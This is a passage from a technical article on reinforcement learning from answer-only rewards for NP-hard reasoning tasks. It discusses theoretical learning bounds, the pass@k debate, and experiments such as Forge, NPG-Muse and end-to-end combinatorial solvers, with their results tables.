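In one of their examples, the prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1, accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt was 1, and rejects everything else. The right procedure is therefore to write 1 twice. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each position. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 2p/(1 − p).

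| Chance of writing 1 | Success after a first 1 | Success after a first 2 | Ratio for writing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2 |

The model that starts at 50% learns to write 1 every time and always succeeds. The model that starts at 25% gets more rewards for writing 2, so it writes 1 less and less often. It ends up always writing 2, 2, which is right half the time. The dividing line is p = 1/3, so training on the same problem with the same rewards can produce either procedure, depending on how often the model writes 1 at the start.

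Barzilai and colleagues also prove how long learning takes when the rewards do favour the right steps. Suppose that throughout training, the right step at each position has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong step has a ratio below 1. For a chain of S steps, the number of training rounds needed is then at most on the order of

(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m².

Here m is the smaller of the tolerated error rate and the model's initial chance of choosing the right step at its weakest position. If α and m do not shrink as the chain gets longer, the time grows quadratically with S, ignoring the logarithm. This is the case when every wrong step independently reduces the chance of success by a fixed factor. If each wrong step halves that chance, the ratio for a right step is at least 2.

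The time can become exponential when a correct step helps only if nearly all the other steps are also correct. In a version of the hidden parity problem with d bits, α is only 1/2^(d−1).

For satisfiability, rewarding correct verdicts gives a model frequent rewards but little information about its steps. Rewarding satisfying assignments is more informative, but a weak model rarely finds one. The quadratic bound does not avoid NP-hardness either, because the chain may have to be exponentially long.

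Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) are more favourable to rewards for answers. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they prove that learning from these rewards needs at most polynomially more data, as a function of chain length, than learning from feedback on every step. The two results are compatible because their theorem assumes that the data already cover good solutions well enough, and it bounds the number of examples needed, not the computing time. A particular training method can still settle on a wrong procedure, as in the game with two digits.

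Jia and colleagues also show how to get feedback on each step from answers. If a trainer can complete a partial solution many times, as in *Math-Shepherd*, the change in the chance of success at each step can serve as that step's reward.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether rewards for correct answers teach a model to do anything it could not already do. The dispute centres on *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yang Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Models trained with rewards scored higher than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often scored higher when both were given many attempts.

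A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. If a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on a single attempt, it has a 99.9% chance with 64 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 90% on half the problems and reduces it to zero on the rest, the trained model scores 45% with one attempt but only 50% with 64, because it can no longer solve the other half.

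*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that rewards create new abilities by improving the model's performance on sub-tasks it can combine. The arithmetic supports this for long chains. A model that gets each of 50 steps right half the time will practically never complete all of them in any feasible number of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will complete the chain about 60% of the time, solving a problem that was out of reach without learning any new individual skill.

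The question was still open in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). It cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that starting a response with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of Qwen3's gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly teach a model when to use methods it already has.

For NP-hard problems with checkable solutions, rewards for correct answers have a practical benefit even under the narrower interpretation. A user can sample many solutions from a base model and let a program pick the best, so a model that finds equally good solutions in fewer attempts saves computation.

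### Ten tasks and a small model

Li, Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, without worked solutions on ten NP-hard tasks, including the travelling salesperson problem, finding the largest clique and scheduling meetings. Their follow-up in *Forge* (2026) compared this model with a version fine-tuned on 10,000 reasoning traces from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. They kept only traces whose solutions were more than half as good as a conventional heuristic's.

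The test had 100 problems per task, and these problems were larger than those in training. Quality is the model's result relative to the heuristic's, with invalid answers counting as zero.

| Model | Valid answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 29.6% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 56.8% | 43.0% |
| Trained with rewards | 93.1% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 36.2% |
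| OpenAI o3 | 91.5% | 76.9% |

Rewards raised the share of valid answers far more than traces did, but average quality was nearly the same because the trace-trained model's valid answers were better. Dividing average quality by the share of valid answers shows that they were on average 76% as good as the heuristic's, compared with 50% for the reward-trained model. Part of that difference may be because the trace-trained model's valid answers were on easier problems. Fine-tuning on traces also lowered the average score on five general tests from 50.4 to 38.4, while training with rewards raised it to 53.6.

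The weakness is clearest in route planning. In a separate experiment on the travelling salesperson problem alone, the best version always produced a valid tour, but its average quality was only 29.0%. Visiting 50 cities scattered at random over a square in random order gives about 22%. The distances in this test may follow another pattern, but the model had evidently learned to visit every city without learning much about finding a short route. Li, Fang and colleagues, in *Forge*, consider a route three times longer than necessary "functionally useless".

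The reward design explains some of these results. When the researchers rewarded validity alone, 86.6% of answers were valid, but average quality was only 17.8% because any valid solution earned full marks. The starting model also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek R1's traces began with 4.7% valid answers and reached only 32.3%. Its long chains of thought may have exceeded the 4,096-token training limit, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

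Their generator builds each problem around a known valid solution, so the biases of planted data may apply here too. The test problems came from the same generator, so testing on them could not reveal these biases.

### Traces first and rewards second

In the *NPG-Muse* project, Wang, Chen and colleagues combined the two methods by fine-tuning models on their 9,000 traces, which came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and then training the models with rewards. An optimal solution earned 2 points, a valid but worse one earned at most 0.5, and an invalid one lost 1 point. The models also gained 1 point for using the right format and lost 1 for repeating themselves.

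All the training problems were small, with at most nine points for routes and graph editing and 14 for cliques. The large test problems had 10 to 20 points, or 15 to 30 for cliques. The table gives the share of optimal answers from the version based on Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Before training | After traces | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesperson, small | 24.8% | 76.4% | 82.2% |
| Graph editing, small | 23.4% | 58.0% | 63.0% |
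| Largest clique, small | 22.4% | 84.2% | 93.6% |
| Travelling salesperson, large | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Graph editing, large | 2.0% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Largest clique, large | 1.6% | 23.8% | 57.2% |

On small problems, the traces produced most of the improvement. On large cliques, rewards more than doubled the share of optimal answers, although the model had never trained on problems of that size. One likely reason is that the model wasted fewer tokens. It averaged 12,837 tokens per large clique problem after fine-tuning, often repeating itself, and 8,018 after training with rewards. Length generalization remained poor on the other two tasks.

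The version based on Qwen2.5-7B slightly outperformed the model that wrote its traces, giving optimal answers to 28.1% of large problems compared with 26.5%. But Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test rewards without the traces, so their experiment does not show whether the traces were necessary.

### Solutions without steps

In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the result that most challenges the case for traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 500,000 problems of each of seven NP-hard types, paired with solutions from specialised solvers. The model learned to write the solution without reasoning first. They then trained it with rewards for valid and near-optimal solutions, using groups of eight attempts on at most 3,200 problems per type.

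The table gives the share of valid answers, followed by how much worse those answers were, on average, than the reference solver's. In the last column, the model generated eight solutions and a program chose the best valid one.

| Problem | Solutions only | Rewards added | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesperson | 89% / 2.30% | 91% / 2.32% | 100% / 1.07% |
| Route with a distance limit | 54% / 2.32% | 92% / 4.25% | 100% / 1.85% |
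| Deliveries with limited vehicle capacity | 59% / 6.02% | 80% / 8.27% | 100% / 4.53% |
| Largest unconnected set | 80% / 1.71% | 83% / 1.34% | 94% / 1.04% |
| Smallest vertex cover | 98% / 2.41% | 98% / 2.39% | 100% / 1.29% |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 100% / 2.22% | 100% / 2.12% | 100% / 1.03% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 100% / 11.01% | 100% / 10.94% | 100% / 8.20% |

The often-quoted gaps of 1.03% to 8.20% come from the last column, so they depend on sampling as well as training. The model had most of its ability after the first stage. Rewards made a large difference only on the two problems where the model often broke a numerical limit.

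The other models in the comparison did much worse. GPT-4o produced valid tours for 39% of the travelling salesperson problems, with an average gap of 34%, and DeepSeek R1 did so for 48%, with a gap of 71%. On one problem with 48 cities, R1 wrote more than 10,000 tokens, switched repeatedly between strategies and gave a route that visited many cities twice. The trained model also outperformed many simple algorithms. On travelling salesperson problems with 70 to 100 cities, its best-of-eight gap was 1.34%, compared with 4.86% for a standard insertion method. But the commercial solver Gurobi found optimal answers to the vertex-cover and unconnected-set problems in a similar amount of time.

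These results refute the broad claim that answers alone cannot teach a model to handle NP-hard problems. Jiang, Wu and colleagues trained only a rank-64 adapter, so the results also add to the evidence that an adapter can learn a great deal from enough examples.

The learning theorems still hold, partly because the "answers" here are complete solutions. As with the maze paths described earlier, the model can work step by step as it writes a tour. Many of its choices are also easy to predict, since the next city on a good tour is usually close by and the prompt listed each city's two nearest neighbours. In the parity problem, by contrast, the answer is a single bit. Training on tour lengths without the tours would be closer to that problem.

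The model also learned to approximate, which can be much easier than finding an optimum. Even with eight attempts, it came within 1% of the reference on only 44% of the largest travelling salesperson problems. On the largest job-shop problems, it never came within 5%.

To respect a distance limit or a vehicle's capacity, a solver has to keep a running total, but the model's written solution contains none. Its invalid answers usually exceeded these limits only slightly, by an average of 2.8% for distance and 5.2% for capacity. After training with rewards, the average unused distance on routes with a distance limit rose from 32 to 195 units, which suggests that the model became more cautious rather than better at adding up distances. A trace with running totals might let it use more of the allowance safely, but Jiang, Wu and colleagues did not train a version with written steps.
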